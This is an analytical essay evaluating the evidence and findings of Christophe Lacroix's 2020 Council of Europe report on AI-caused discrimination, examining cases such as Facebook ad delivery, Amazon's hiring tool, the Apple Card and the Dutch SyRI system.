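# Christophe Lacroix's 2020 Council of Europe Report on Discrimination Caused by AI: Its Evidence and Findings

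## What the report is and how it was made

Christophe Lacroix's *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2020) is a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) on software used to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment or a university place. Lacroix, a Belgian socialist member of the Assembly, argued that such software was already discriminating against women, ethnic minorities, poor people and others, and that legislators had a duty to treat this as a human-rights problem. The Assembly published the report on 29 September 2020 as Doc. 15151, and in October it adopted two short texts drafted by Lacroix.

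The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. It had 47 member states in 2020. Its members commit to respecting the European Convention on Human Rights, as the European Court of Human Rights interprets it. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, makes the organisation's decisions. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) consists of members of the national parliaments and can make recommendations but not binding law.

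When PACE takes up a subject, one of its committees appoints a member as rapporteur to prepare the report and draft the texts for the vote. These texts can be resolutions or recommendations, neither of which binds governments. A resolution sets out the Assembly's position, and in the resolution based on this report, the Assembly called on governments, national parliaments and developers to act. A recommendation is a request to the Committee of Ministers, which then replies.

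The rest of the document is an explanatory memorandum of 81 numbered paragraphs in Lacroix's own name. It contains all the cases, but the members voted only on the two drafts. In Resolution 2343 (2020), PACE did endorse one broad factual statement, that the use of AI "has been found to cause or exacerbate discrimination" in access to work, housing, justice and welfare, among other things. The resolution mentions no specific company or system, so the unanimous votes were not endorsements of what Lacroix wrote about Amazon, Facebook or the Dutch welfare authorities.

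### The legal terms

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, as when an employer tells a program to reject women. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and cannot be adequately justified. For example, a bank's refusal to lend in certain postcodes might disadvantage an ethnic minority in this way. The postcode is then a proxy, a piece of information that stands in for a protected characteristic because it correlates with it. Discrimination by association means treating someone worse because of a real or supposed link to a protected group. A person treated worse because their browsing suggests a tie to a religious minority could complain on this ground without belonging to that minority.

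Lacroix wanted national law to cover all of these. His reason, given in paragraph 68, was that some countries do not allow the collection of ethnic data, yet an algorithm can infer ethnic origin from a postcode, search interests or the parents' country of birth. An organisation can therefore put a minority at a disadvantage without recording anyone's ethnicity, and a ban on direct discrimination alone would often not cover this.

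### The motion and the hearings

The report began with a motion that Damien Thiéry, a Belgian liberal, and 23 other members tabled on 22 January 2019 (Doc. 14808). Lacroix signed it, as did Rik Daems, who was President of the Assembly by the time of the vote. Thirteen of the 24 signatories sat with the liberals, nine with the socialists and two with the centre-right. In PACE's motion (2019), they argued that machine learning works from existing data "and thus tends to reproduce discriminatory outcomes", so its use risks amplifying the bias already in society. They cited no cases or studies. They asked the Assembly to identify the main risks and some good practices, and to draw up concrete proposals.

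Lacroix's brief thus assumed that the danger was real. He added the claim that harm was already occurring, and he titled the longest chapter of the memorandum "The use of AI already produces discriminatory results".

The Assembly referred the motion to its Committee on Equality and Non-Discrimination on 12 April 2019. The committee appointed Lacroix on 25 June, after he declared that he had no conflict of interest, according to PACE's *Carnet de bord* (June 2019), the committee's synopsis of that month's meetings.

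On 12 September 2019, in Paris, the committee discussed an introductory note and heard two experts. According to PACE's news item on the hearing, Alice Coucke, a machine-learning scientist at the Paris company Snips, traced bias to three origins: common datasets under-represent some groups, people pass their own prejudices into the labels they attach to data, and historical records reflect years of social inequality. Coucke also said that the AI workforce lacked diversity. Lacroix credited her only on this last theme, in a footnote at the end of a paragraph on workplace culture. In that paragraph, he claims that women in technology companies leave mid-career twice as often as men. The footnote cites her talk and a book by Safiya Umoja Noble on search engines, but no survey from which the figure might come.

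Aydan Iyigüngör of the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights described two ways to detect discrimination by an algorithm. The first is to test the system with invented profiles. An investigator might submit two applicants who are alike in everything except sex and compare the results. Researchers call this an audit study, and outsiders can run one without the help of the system's owner. The second is to assess which data contributed most to an outcome, which generally requires much closer access to the system. This was the most useful testimony for anyone who has to prove a case, but little of it reached the memorandum. Lacroix asked for "rigorous bias testing" before and after a system goes into use, but did not explain how to do it with test profiles and did not cite Iyigüngör.

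PACE's *Carnet de bord* (September 2019) also lists Tamás Kádár as a speaker that day. Kádár was from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies (the national institutions that promote equal treatment and help victims), and he addressed the committee on a different report, about ethnic profiling. Iyigüngör took part in both discussions.

Lacroix also spoke at the September hearing. He warned that AI outside democratic regulation risked "leading to increasing human rights violations", and said he aimed to define a basic international framework for human-oriented AI. Both statements appear almost unchanged in paragraphs 3 and 5 of the memorandum a year later. He seems to have formed his thesis before he had most of his evidence, and to have used the hearings more to illustrate it than to test it.

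The committee held its second hearing on 4 December 2019. According to PACE's *Carnet de bord* (December 2019), Christiaan van Veen was the only expert to speak on Lacroix's subject, and he did so by video link. Van Veen directed a project on the digital welfare state and human rights at New York University School of Law and advised the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty. He influenced the report more than any other witness. Lacroix attributed the examples in his public-sector chapter, mostly welfare systems, to van Veen's presentation, although he must have added the passages on the pandemic and on the school grades of August 2020 later. He gave no other reference for the Polish, Austrian, Swedish and Australian systems.

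Three witnesses spoke across the two hearings, and none of them represented a company or public authority whose system Lacroix later criticised.

### What counted as AI

Lacroix took his account of the technology from two presentations at the OECD, whose parliamentary group on AI first met on 26 February 2020. Theodoros Evgeniou told the group that if experience plus learning makes human intelligence, then "big data" plus machine learning makes artificial intelligence. In paragraph 8, Lacroix used Jonathan Frankle's description of machine learning, in which people define a mathematical model, with techniques such as artificial neural networks, and the model learns from a dataset to make accurate predictions about new situations.

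A regulator also has to decide what counts as AI, and Lacroix saw problems with both broad and narrow definitions. A definition that covered all computer code would make every word processor and website a form of AI. A definition that listed current techniques would soon be out of date; Evgeniou had told the OECD group that the number of scientific articles in the field was growing by 30% a year. Following Frankle, Lacroix wrote that preventing discrimination depends on what these systems do, so the rules should cover systems that automate decisions, "in particular where they are based on machine learning". His test is whether software makes choices about people or puts things in order, such as who gets an interview, how much benefit a claimant receives, or which news item comes first.

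This rule is sensible for a legislator, because a family that loses its benefit loses the same money whether a neural network or a fixed formula made the mistake. But it means that "AI" in the report's title includes software that was never trained on data. Cases involving such software are not evidence for the mechanism described in the original motion, in which a system trained on old records reproduces the prejudices in them.

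Other committees were preparing six reports on AI at the same time, on democratic governance, policing and criminal justice, health care, labour markets, brain-computer interfaces and autonomous vehicles. Lacroix left most of those fields to them, but he wrote briefly about COMPAS, an American program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and about policing that sends officers back to the same poor neighbourhoods. He kept hiring fully within the scope of his report, despite the parallel one on labour markets. He set fake news aside as a separate issue.

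### The votes and the ministers' reply

The committee adopted both drafts unanimously on 11 September 2020. The full Assembly would normally have debated them in Strasbourg in October, but the pandemic prevented this. On 14 September the Assembly's Bureau agreed to replace the session with an enlarged meeting of the Standing Committee, and on 22 September the President decided to hold it remotely (PACE, 2020). The Standing Committee has about 60 senior members and acts for the Assembly between sessions. Any Assembly member could speak at the enlarged meeting, but only Standing Committee members could vote (PACE, *'Enlarged' Standing Committee*, 2020).

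PACE members dealt with all seven AI reports on 22 October. *Procès-verbal* (2020), PACE's minutes of the meeting, records 30 votes for Lacroix's resolution and 31 for his recommendation, with none against. The texts became Resolution 2343 and Recommendation 2183. About half of those entitled to vote did so, and in the same round they passed the texts on democratic governance and criminal justice, again with no votes against. The lack of opposition shows that the subject was uncontroversial among those present, but it is weak evidence that anyone had examined the cases.

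Members could table written amendments before the meeting opened, according to PACE's agenda (2020). The minutes show no vote on any amendment to Lacroix's texts, and the adopted versions differ from the drafts only in wording. "Tech companies" became "technology companies", and paragraph 14 of the resolution gained the word "international" before "human rights standards". Paragraph 4 of the draft called for AI systems to "incorporate" full respect for equality in their design, while the adopted text asks designers to take it into account, which is perhaps slightly softer. The only change of any substance in PACE's Recommendation 2183 (2020) is an added reference to the revised European Social Charter beside the original one. No demands were added or removed. The Assembly's press office apparently worked from the draft, since PACE's news item on the adoption quotes a sentence about legislators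 that is worded differently in the final text.

The Committee of Ministers replied eleven months later, on 22 September 2021. It had sent the recommendation, for information and possible comments, to the steering committees on anti-discrimination (CDADI) and on human rights (CDDH), and to CAHAI, the ad hoc committee studying a legal framework for AI. The Committee of Ministers' reply (2021) contains no comments from any of them. The ministers wrote that they shared the Assembly's concerns about the "potential risks" of AI for equality. They added that AI can also help to fight discrimination by detecting and reducing human bias, a point Lacroix had not made.

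The ministers' "potential" is much weaker than Lacroix's "already", but the Assembly had softened the wording before they did. Its recommendation spoke only of a "particularly serious potential impact", and asked the ministers to take this into account when they assessed the need for an international legal framework. They answered that they would bear it in mind in future work. They also reported that they had given priority to CAHAI's work in May 2021, and that negotiations on a binding instrument should start by May 2022. Lacroix should not be credited with those negotiations, because CAHAI had begun its work in November 2019, ten months before his committee voted.

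### The sources behind the memorandum

Lacroix carried out no investigation of his own. The committee could send its rapporteurs on fact-finding visits, and in the second half of 2019 it authorised one to Finland for a report on contraception and one to the Netherlands for a report on foreign policy. The synopses of its June, September and December meetings list none for the report on AI. Lacroix worked from the hearings, the OECD talks and published material. The memorandum and its appendix carry 62 footnotes. (The notes are in the PDF; the web version omits them.)

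Much of that material is journalism, from Reuters, *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and *MIT Technology Review* among others. Lacroix cites a few writers repeatedly. Cathy O'Neil's popular book *Weapons of Math Destruction* appears in four notes, on hiring tests, the limits of data, COMPAS and policing. One news article by Karen Hao on Facebook's advertising appears in three. The legal chapter relies mostly on Council of Europe texts, EU directives and an OECD recommendation.

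The report draws less on academic research. Lacroix used scholarly books by Noble and Taina Bucher, but the only article he cited from an academic journal is a legal analysis by Sandra Wachter, then still forthcoming. For experiments with online advertising, he cited a university's news page and Hao's article instead of the papers that describe the researchers' methods. Two references in the notes have evidently been swapped. A *Guardian* article about YouTube's algorithm is cited for a quotation from Evan Williams, a founder of Twitter, and a *New York Times* article about Williams is cited for an experiment on YouTube.

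This is normal for a parliamentary report, which is meant to persuade legislators to act. But a claim in the memorandum can be no stronger than the evidence behind its footnote. That evidence may be a controlled experiment reported secondhand, a regulator's formal charge or, for the Apple Card, a series of tweets.

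## Evidence from private companies: advertising, hiring, credit and recommendations

Lacroix called his company cases "more than mere anecdotes" and wrote that they showed AI was already discriminating. This fairly describes the two advertising studies he relied on, which were controlled experiments. It fits the hiring cases less well and does not fit the Apple Card case, where a regulator later examined the complaints and found no unlawful discrimination.

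### Job advertisements on Google

In paragraph 18, Lacroix wrote that significantly fewer women than men are shown online advertisements from companies that help people find highly paid jobs. The experiment behind this claim used automated browsers instead of people. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) ran 1,000 of these browsers and used Google's settings page to declare half of them female and half male. Every browser then visited the same 100 employment websites and collected the ads that Google served on the *Times of India* website.

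The researchers assigned the sex setting at random, so a reliable difference in the ads had to come from that setting. To look for one, they trained a classifier on the ads from 900 browsers and had it guess the sex setting of the other 100 from their ads. It guessed correctly 93% of the time, which would happen by chance less than once in 20,000 tries. The ads that best identified the male browsers promoted a coaching service for executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

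This was one of five experiments on gender, and the other four found no significant difference. When Datta and colleagues repeated the set-up two months later, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male browsers, but that was too few for a statistical conclusion. The finding therefore rests on one advertiser's campaign in May 2014, but Lacroix's present tense ("are shown") makes it sound like an ongoing feature of the internet.

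The researchers also could not tell who was responsible. The coaching company may have asked for a male audience, which Google's policies allowed, or Google's software may have predicted that men were more likely to click. Lacroix presented the result as an example of advertising "based on machine learning", but if the advertiser selected men, no machine learning was needed. Either way, changing only the declared sex changed the job-related ads, which is close to the definition of direct discrimination.

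### How Facebook's delivery skews an audience

To avoid the problem of responsibility, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues placed their own Facebook ads for *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), so they knew that nobody had asked for a male or a white audience. They spent more than $8,500 on ads. They advertised eleven kinds of job, including doctor, lumberjack, janitor and taxi driver, with five different pictures for each. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, and linked to real job listings.

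Facebook reports the sex of the people an ad reaches but not their race. So the researchers took names from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, and built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They then used Facebook's breakdown by location to estimate the breakdown by race. They could not classify about 10% of deliveries, which fell outside the chosen areas.

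The lumberjack ads reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the janitor ads' audience was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, supermarket cashier ads went to an 85% female audience and taxi ads to a 75% Black one. Lacroix reported in paragraph 21 that ads for "lower-paid work" such as these went to a higher proportion of minorities. This is roughly right, but the study compared only Black and white users, and the lumberjack ads suggest the pattern followed job stereotypes more than pay.

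This can happen because the advertiser decides only who *may* see an ad. Each time a place for an ad opens up on someone's screen, Facebook holds an automatic auction among all the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

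The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click, and the software predicts a 3% chance that a man will click and a 1% chance that a woman will. Leaving quality aside, the job ad scores 6 cents for him and 2 cents for her. If a rival ad scores 4 cents for both, he sees the job ad and she sees the rival ad. This happens even though nobody chose to exclude her, and the employer will probably never find out.

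To check that the prediction itself was responsible, Ali and colleagues took pictures that would stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent. Users saw a blank white square, but the image file still held the original data. When the researchers ran these ads across the United States, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% men for the invisible "female" ones. Users could not see the difference between the pictures, so Facebook's software had evidently classified them and chosen the audience accordingly, before it had any clicks to learn from.

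They found that an advertiser's budget also affected who saw an ad, regardless of its content. The same ad's audience was more than 55% men on a very low budget and less than 45% men on a high one. The likely explanation is that other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions for them. This complicates Lacroix's account in paragraph 51, where he blamed algorithms optimised for engagement and business goals without regard to equal access. Even if a platform stopped predicting clicks, competition between advertisers would still skew who sees a low-budget job ad.

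Paragraph 51 also shifts from a hypothetical to a statement of fact. Lacroix wrote that if showing homes for sale to more white users increased engagement, the algorithm would do so, then continued "This happened because...". In the experiment, the estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale, a difference in the direction his example describes. But the ads differed in wording, picture, price and type of property, and the researchers said they could not tell which of these mattered.

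The researchers were also careful to call their results "skew". They thought skewed delivery of job and housing ads could be discriminatory in law, but they made no claim about how such ads are delivered in general. Their study is still the best evidence in Lacroix's private-sector chapter, because it isolates the platform's contribution to the skew and shows that a ban on discriminatory targeting would leave part of the problem unsolved.

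### The housing case against Facebook

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with encouraging, enabling and causing housing discrimination. Lacroix focused on Facebook's tools for advertisers, which let them hide housing ads from certain neighbourhoods or from people interested in "hijab fashion" or "Hispanic culture". Advertisers could also restrict an audience to people Facebook classed as "Christian" or "Childfree", according to Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Settles Lawsuit Stemming from HUD Discrimination Complaint*. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica had shown in 2016 that such tools existed by running housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities".

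A charge of this kind is a formal accusation, made after officials have investigated and concluded that the company broke the law. It is stronger evidence than a newspaper story, but it does not prove the officials right, because no judge has yet heard the defence. Facebook answered that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues published their results within a week of the charge.

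Lacroix correctly wrote "charged", but he then gave the impression that Facebook had dealt with the matter by agreeing to change its algorithms. His footnotes date that agreement to 19 March 2019, before the charge. The agreement settled other lawsuits, and the charge was still unresolved when PACE voted. The agreement mainly removed targeting options such as age, gender and postcode from ads for housing, jobs and credit. A later audit, which Imana and colleagues summarise, found that Facebook's tools for finding "similar" users still showed demographic bias after the settlement.

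Facebook chose to have the case heard in federal court, so the housing department referred it to the Department of Justice. That department sued on 21 June 2022, after Facebook had renamed itself Meta and the two sides had agreed on a settlement. The government challenged the delivery algorithm as well as the targeting tools, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. The government alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to stop using its tool for finding similar users for housing ads and to build a system to correct skewed delivery.

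A judge approved the settlement six days later, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The outcome still supports Lacroix more than the charge did, since Meta accepted court oversight of the mechanism that Ali and colleagues had measured. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, a public authority, the housing department, had opened the complaint on its own initiative. This fits Lacroix's point that individuals can hardly contest this kind of discrimination because "they cannot know what they are not seeing".

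Meta's correction is called the Variance Reduction System. For each housing ad, it compares each group's share of the ad's views with that group's share of all the ads that eligible users have recently seen on Meta. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women should each receive 50% of the views, but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce the variance. Among ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta must keep the variance below 10% for 91.7% of ads when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

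An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks the figures, and court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. But Guidehouse runs no test ads and works from data that Meta supplies. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of test ads, with and without the correction. They found that the correction reduced the variance but also made each person more expensive to reach, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

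The settlement allows this because it counts views rather than people. Meta can meet a target by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few users, or by cutting delivery to the better-served group without improving it for anyone else. The researchers' alternative, which splits the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so fairness did not require this loss. Lacroix wrote in paragraph 62 that companies faced with evidence of discrimination "do find ways to resolve the problem", but it took almost four years and a federal lawsuit for Meta to introduce a partial remedy.

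One other advertising claim should be set aside. In paragraph 19, Lacroix wrote that New York's Department of Financial Services had been asked to investigate tax-return companies for allegedly using Google's advertising features to hide free filing options from people on low incomes. Footnote 12 cites a press release whose title concerns advertisers' use of *Facebook* to discriminate. This appears to be the wrong source, and even the right one would show only that someone had requested an investigation into an allegation.

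### Hiring tools

The Amazon case is probably the best-known example in the memorandum, and Lacroix covers it in three sentences. Amazon spent years developing a recruiting tool, trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, and abandoned it because it "displayed gender bias". His source is a Reuters article from October 2018.

This is good evidence that a capable company with plenty of data can build a biased tool by training it on the company's own past data. It is weaker evidence for the chapter title's claim that AI "already produces discriminatory results", because Lacroix did not report that any woman lost a job or an interview through the tool. An employer that discovers bias and drops the software also appears to have done what he wanted employers to do. Unlike the advertising studies, a press account does not provide a method that outsiders can repeat or figures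 they can check. In *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a study for the Council of Europe, Xenidis (2025) still described this mechanism as a possibility, writing that a system trained on past hiring "could" favour men.

Lacroix's other hiring example is automated personality tests, which large companies use to filter applicants. He wrote that these tests "have been found to discriminate" against people with mental health disorders and predict job performance poorly. He cited a chapter of Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* for both claims but did not say who had made the finding, which test was involved or how many applicants it had excluded.

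The two claims are legally connected. A test that screens out people with a mental illness may be indirect discrimination, and an employer would naturally defend it by arguing that it identifies good workers. That defence fails if the test does not identify them. It is therefore important to measure how well such tests predict job performance, and a popular book is weak evidence for a general claim about this.

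Outsiders cannot examine a hiring tool as easily as an ad platform, where anyone can buy an ad and look at the results. The obstacles are partly legal. At a panel on AI-assisted hiring in October 2025, the legal researcher Nina Baranowska explained that checking a tool for bias while it is in use requires sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity. *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination* (Keita, 2025) reports her saying that the exceptions in the EU's AI Act for handling such data mainly cover testing before use. Applicants' consent is a doubtful substitute, because jobseekers cannot freely refuse. Baranowska's project has therefore worked on a technique that lets organisations compute a joint result without revealing their data to each other.

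### The Apple Card

Lacroix wrote in paragraph 22 that similar problems "have been shown to arise" when AI systems assess creditworthiness. His only example was the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched in the United States in August 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs. He wrote that hundreds of customers had complained that men received limits many times higher than women "in an identical situation". His footnote cites an Apple announcement, a series of tweets and a Bloomberg article. According to the article's headline, the tweets had led to an investigation of Goldman Sachs, which indicates that a regulator was still looking into what Lacroix described as "shown".

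The New York State Department of Financial Services, the regulator that appears in paragraph 19, finished its investigation in March 2021, six months after Lacroix's report came out. Its staff analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. They used regression, a statistical method that can compare women and men while holding other factors constant. The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact.

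It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. In every case the bank could point to factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. The original complaint came from a technology entrepreneur who had received a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. In couples like this, often only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one, but the couples had assumed that shared finances made them identical applicants.

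Lacroix's "have been shown" was premature in September 2020, and the Apple Card has not been valid evidence for it since March 2021. Paragraph 22 cites no other lender, so his statement is left without support. The investigation also undercuts paragraph 60, where he used the card as an example of an algorithm whose own designers cannot explain its results. The bank could explain the results but had not explained them to its customers.

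The customers had a point on that narrower complaint. US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for setting a low limit, and Goldman Sachs made new cardholders wait six months before they could ask for a higher one. The bank dropped the waiting period within days of the tweets. The New York State Department of Financial Services criticised its customer service and transparency.

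A defender of Lacroix could also say that the regulator's question was too narrow, because comparing women and men with the same credit history cannot show whether women tend to have thinner histories because of past discrimination, or because couples put loans in the husband's name. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality". This is a serious argument about credit scoring as a whole, but the claim in paragraph 22 was that women received less than men in the same position.

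### YouTube and extreme content

Lacroix discussed recommendations separately from decisions about jobs, housing and credit. He wrote that social media algorithms had been shown to recommend "increasingly radicalised viewpoints". His main evidence was a test by Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google employee, who wrote a program to examine the videos YouTube recommended during the 2016 US presidential election to people who had watched videos about Trump or Clinton. Many of the recommended videos expressed extreme views. Whichever candidate viewers started with, the recommendations ended up favouring Trump, often through conspiracy videos about Clinton.

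Like the advertising audits, the test was run from outside the company. It measured what YouTube recommended. It did not measure what people chose to watch or whether the videos changed their views, so it cannot support the suggestion in paragraph 36 that such material may have decided the election. The recommendations would also have leaned toward Trump, without any preference for extremes, if YouTube held more pro-Trump videos or if those videos were more popular with everyone.

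Lacroix relied on a *New York Times* article by Zeynep Tufekci as evidence that video recommendations tend to escalate. In its examples, videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, jogging led to ultramarathons, and the flu vaccine led to anti-vaccination conspiracy theories. Only the last example is alarming, and none involves hostility towards a protected group.

The mechanism Lacroix proposed is plausible and resembles the one in the Facebook experiment. A company that earns money from advertising wants people to stay on its site, so its software promotes whatever it predicts will hold their attention. He pointed out that companies choose to design their software this way, and that some Scandinavian newspapers had instead designed their algorithms to show readers a wide range of opinion.

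But recommending hateful videos causes a different kind of harm. In the Google experiment, female browsers received fewer ads for a certain service than otherwise identical male ones, so one group was at a disadvantage compared with the other. A hateful video recommended to everyone treats all viewers alike. It injures the people it attacks, who may never have used the site, and the injury depends on what other viewers go on to think and do. Anti-discrimination law is hard to apply here because it depends on whether someone was treated worse or put at a disadvantage. Lacroix, however, claimed that such content can *exacerbate* discrimination by reinforcing prejudice. Testing that claim would require evidence about viewers' attitudes and behaviour, which neither Chaslot's test nor Tufekci's examples provide.

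### Whether American cases count in Europe

Lacroix acknowledged in paragraph 26 that his company examples were "mostly American", but argued that they were relevant to Europe. The firms have millions or even billions of customers on every continent, he wrote, and their algorithms "may produce discriminatory effects in every Council of Europe member State".

The reply is most convincing for Facebook. A platform that ranks ads by predicted clicks has the same commercial reason to do so in Belgium as in North Carolina, and European users' interests also follow stereotypes. The size and direction of the skew could still differ, since they depend on local users and other advertisers' bids.

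The reply fails for the Apple Card because a bank chartered in New York issued it, and Lacroix's footnote says it was for "all US customers". It also fails for Amazon's tool because the company had abandoned it, so it could not affect applicants anywhere. His one European company example, in paragraph 23, concerns Belgian health insurers that wanted to collect customers' health data through smartphone apps. He wrote that this "could" become a source of discrimination, so he was describing a future risk.

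"May produce" is a weaker claim than "already produces". A lack of European cases would count against Lacroix only if Europeans could notice and report them, which there is reason to doubt. At the October 2025 panel, Nele Roekens of Unia, the Belgian equality body, said that awareness of algorithmic harm was growing but formal complaints were few. According to Keita, Roekens attributed this partly to people not knowing enough about how the systems had treated them, and partly to their feeling that a challenge would take more effort than it was worth.

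## Evidence from welfare and other public systems

The public-sector cases weaken the complaint that Lacroix's evidence was American. Of the seven systems he discussed, six were European and one was Australian. Governments used them to look for welfare fraud, calculate benefits, sort the unemployed and award school grades. But most of what he reported about them concerns errors, secrecy and privacy, which don't show discrimination without further argument.

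Lacroix's footnote 19 attributes the examples to Christiaan van Veen's testimony of December 2019. Van Veen knew two of the systems first-hand. In *Why the Digitization of Welfare States is a Pressing Human Rights Issue* (2019), he recalled visiting Britain with the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and getting puzzled looks when they raised the digital side of Universal Credit. In the Dutch case, his project helped the rapporteur, who supported the people suing the state, prepare a brief for the court, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019). Van Veen was therefore well informed but not neutral about the Dutch case, and Lacroix did not mention the brief.

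Lacroix must have added the Dutch court ruling after the hearing, as he did the passages on the pandemic and the school grades, because it dates from February 2020. The records behind the seven cases differ a good deal:

| System | What the software did | What Lacroix's account rests on |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands | Added up points for signs of possible fraud | The results of an earlier pilot, and a court ruling on the law |
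| Robodebt, Australia | Compared yearly income with fortnightly benefit claims | An account of an administrative failure, with an estimate from "some sources" |
| Universal Credit, UK | Calculated monthly benefits | An error rate he attributed to the authorities, and a newspaper column |
| Activity reports, Sweden | Processed jobseekers' reports | An error rate with no named source |
| Profiling, Poland | Sorted the unemployed into three categories | A court ruling, attributed to the wrong court |
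| Profiling, Austria | Sorted the unemployed by their job prospects | A statement that the system existed |
| A-level grades, UK | Adjusted the grades that teachers proposed | Press reports |

### The Dutch fraud search and the water meters

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), let Dutch authorities combine their records on people and search for signs of benefit or tax fraud. Municipalities and national agencies asked the Minister of Social Affairs for permission to use it on a particular project. A government data bureau replaced names with codes and linked the files. The software then gave each person points for anything unusual, and analysts looked at everyone whose total passed a threshold. If they saw no innocent explanation, they passed the case to a local team, which could carry out a check.

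The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch lower house into fraud policy, reprints the list of indicators. A person on a single person's benefit could get 50 points for using less than 12 cubic metres of water a year, because they might be living elsewhere, and 20 points for using more than 90 cubic metres. A person could also get up to 20 points for paying dog tax on three or more dogs.

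Lacroix wrote that in "one of the pilot projects" officials matched data on 63,000 people on low-income benefits with water companies' records to see who was really living alone, and found 42 cases of fraud. These figures do not come from SyRI. The description fits Waterproof, a series of nine projects that ran between 2004 and 2010, which The Hague District Court (2020) treated as part of the practice that came before SyRI. Officials followed Waterproof with an encrypted system called the "black box" and in 2011 developed that into a successor, which they renamed SyRI.

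Paragraph 33 also dates the introduction of SyRI to 2006, but the law that authorised it took effect in January 2014. In 2006 the Dutch data protection authority published a memo setting limits on file matching, partly because of Waterproof. The wrong date does not weaken Lacroix's argument about democratic oversight. He complained of "very little parliamentary debate", and according to the Tweede Kamer both chambers passed the SyRI bill without debate.

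Officials found that 42 of the 63,000 people screened had committed fraud, or about 0.07%, which Lacroix called the "success rate". This figure does not measure the accuracy of the system's flags, which can't be calculated because he did not give the number of people flagged. If the system flagged 60 people, including those 42, then 70% of its flags were right, but if it flagged 6,000, only 0.7% were right and nearly 6,000 innocent people came under suspicion. In either case, officials went through the records of 1,500 people for every fraud they found, which is the figure that matters for privacy.

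Other checks on water use caught more people. In June 2007 Groningen city council said it had caught several hundred this way, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dole cheats caught by water checks* (2007). The pilot Lacroix chose may therefore have been unusually poor.

SyRI did worse than the pilot. The authorities used it in five projects between 2015 and 2019, and the Tweede Kamer found that these produced no signals worth investigating and no enforcement. In Rotterdam, the software picked out 1,263 suspicious addresses, according to The Correspondent. Mayor Ahmed Aboutaleb stopped a neighbourhood project there in the summer of 2019 because "it went too far", DutchNews.nl (2019) reported. As a state secretary, Aboutaleb had signed the letter informing parliament about the black box (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen,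 sociale zekerheid*, 2007).

### What the court in The Hague decided

A coalition of human-rights lawyers, privacy groups and others sued the Dutch state over SyRI, with a trade union's support. On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect because it breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

Although the court found the SyRI law unlawful, it accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion. It also rejected the argument that SyRI was unnecessary because its projects had achieved nothing.

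The main problem was secrecy. The state described its model as a "simple decision tree" but refused to disclose the indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. The court could not check this description, but accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not use deep learning, although the law would have allowed it. Officials could keep a risk report on someone for two years without telling them, so people could not defend themselves against it. The law also allowed 17 broad categories of data, and no independent body had to review a project before it began. For these reasons, the court found no fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life.

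Lacroix summarised most of this correctly in paragraph 28. In paragraph 34, however, he wrote that the Netherlands had violated the privacy of tens of thousands of people and their right to be presumed innocent. He can only have meant the 63,000 people in the water pilot, but the judgment was about the later law. It also rested on the right to private life, not the presumption of innocence.

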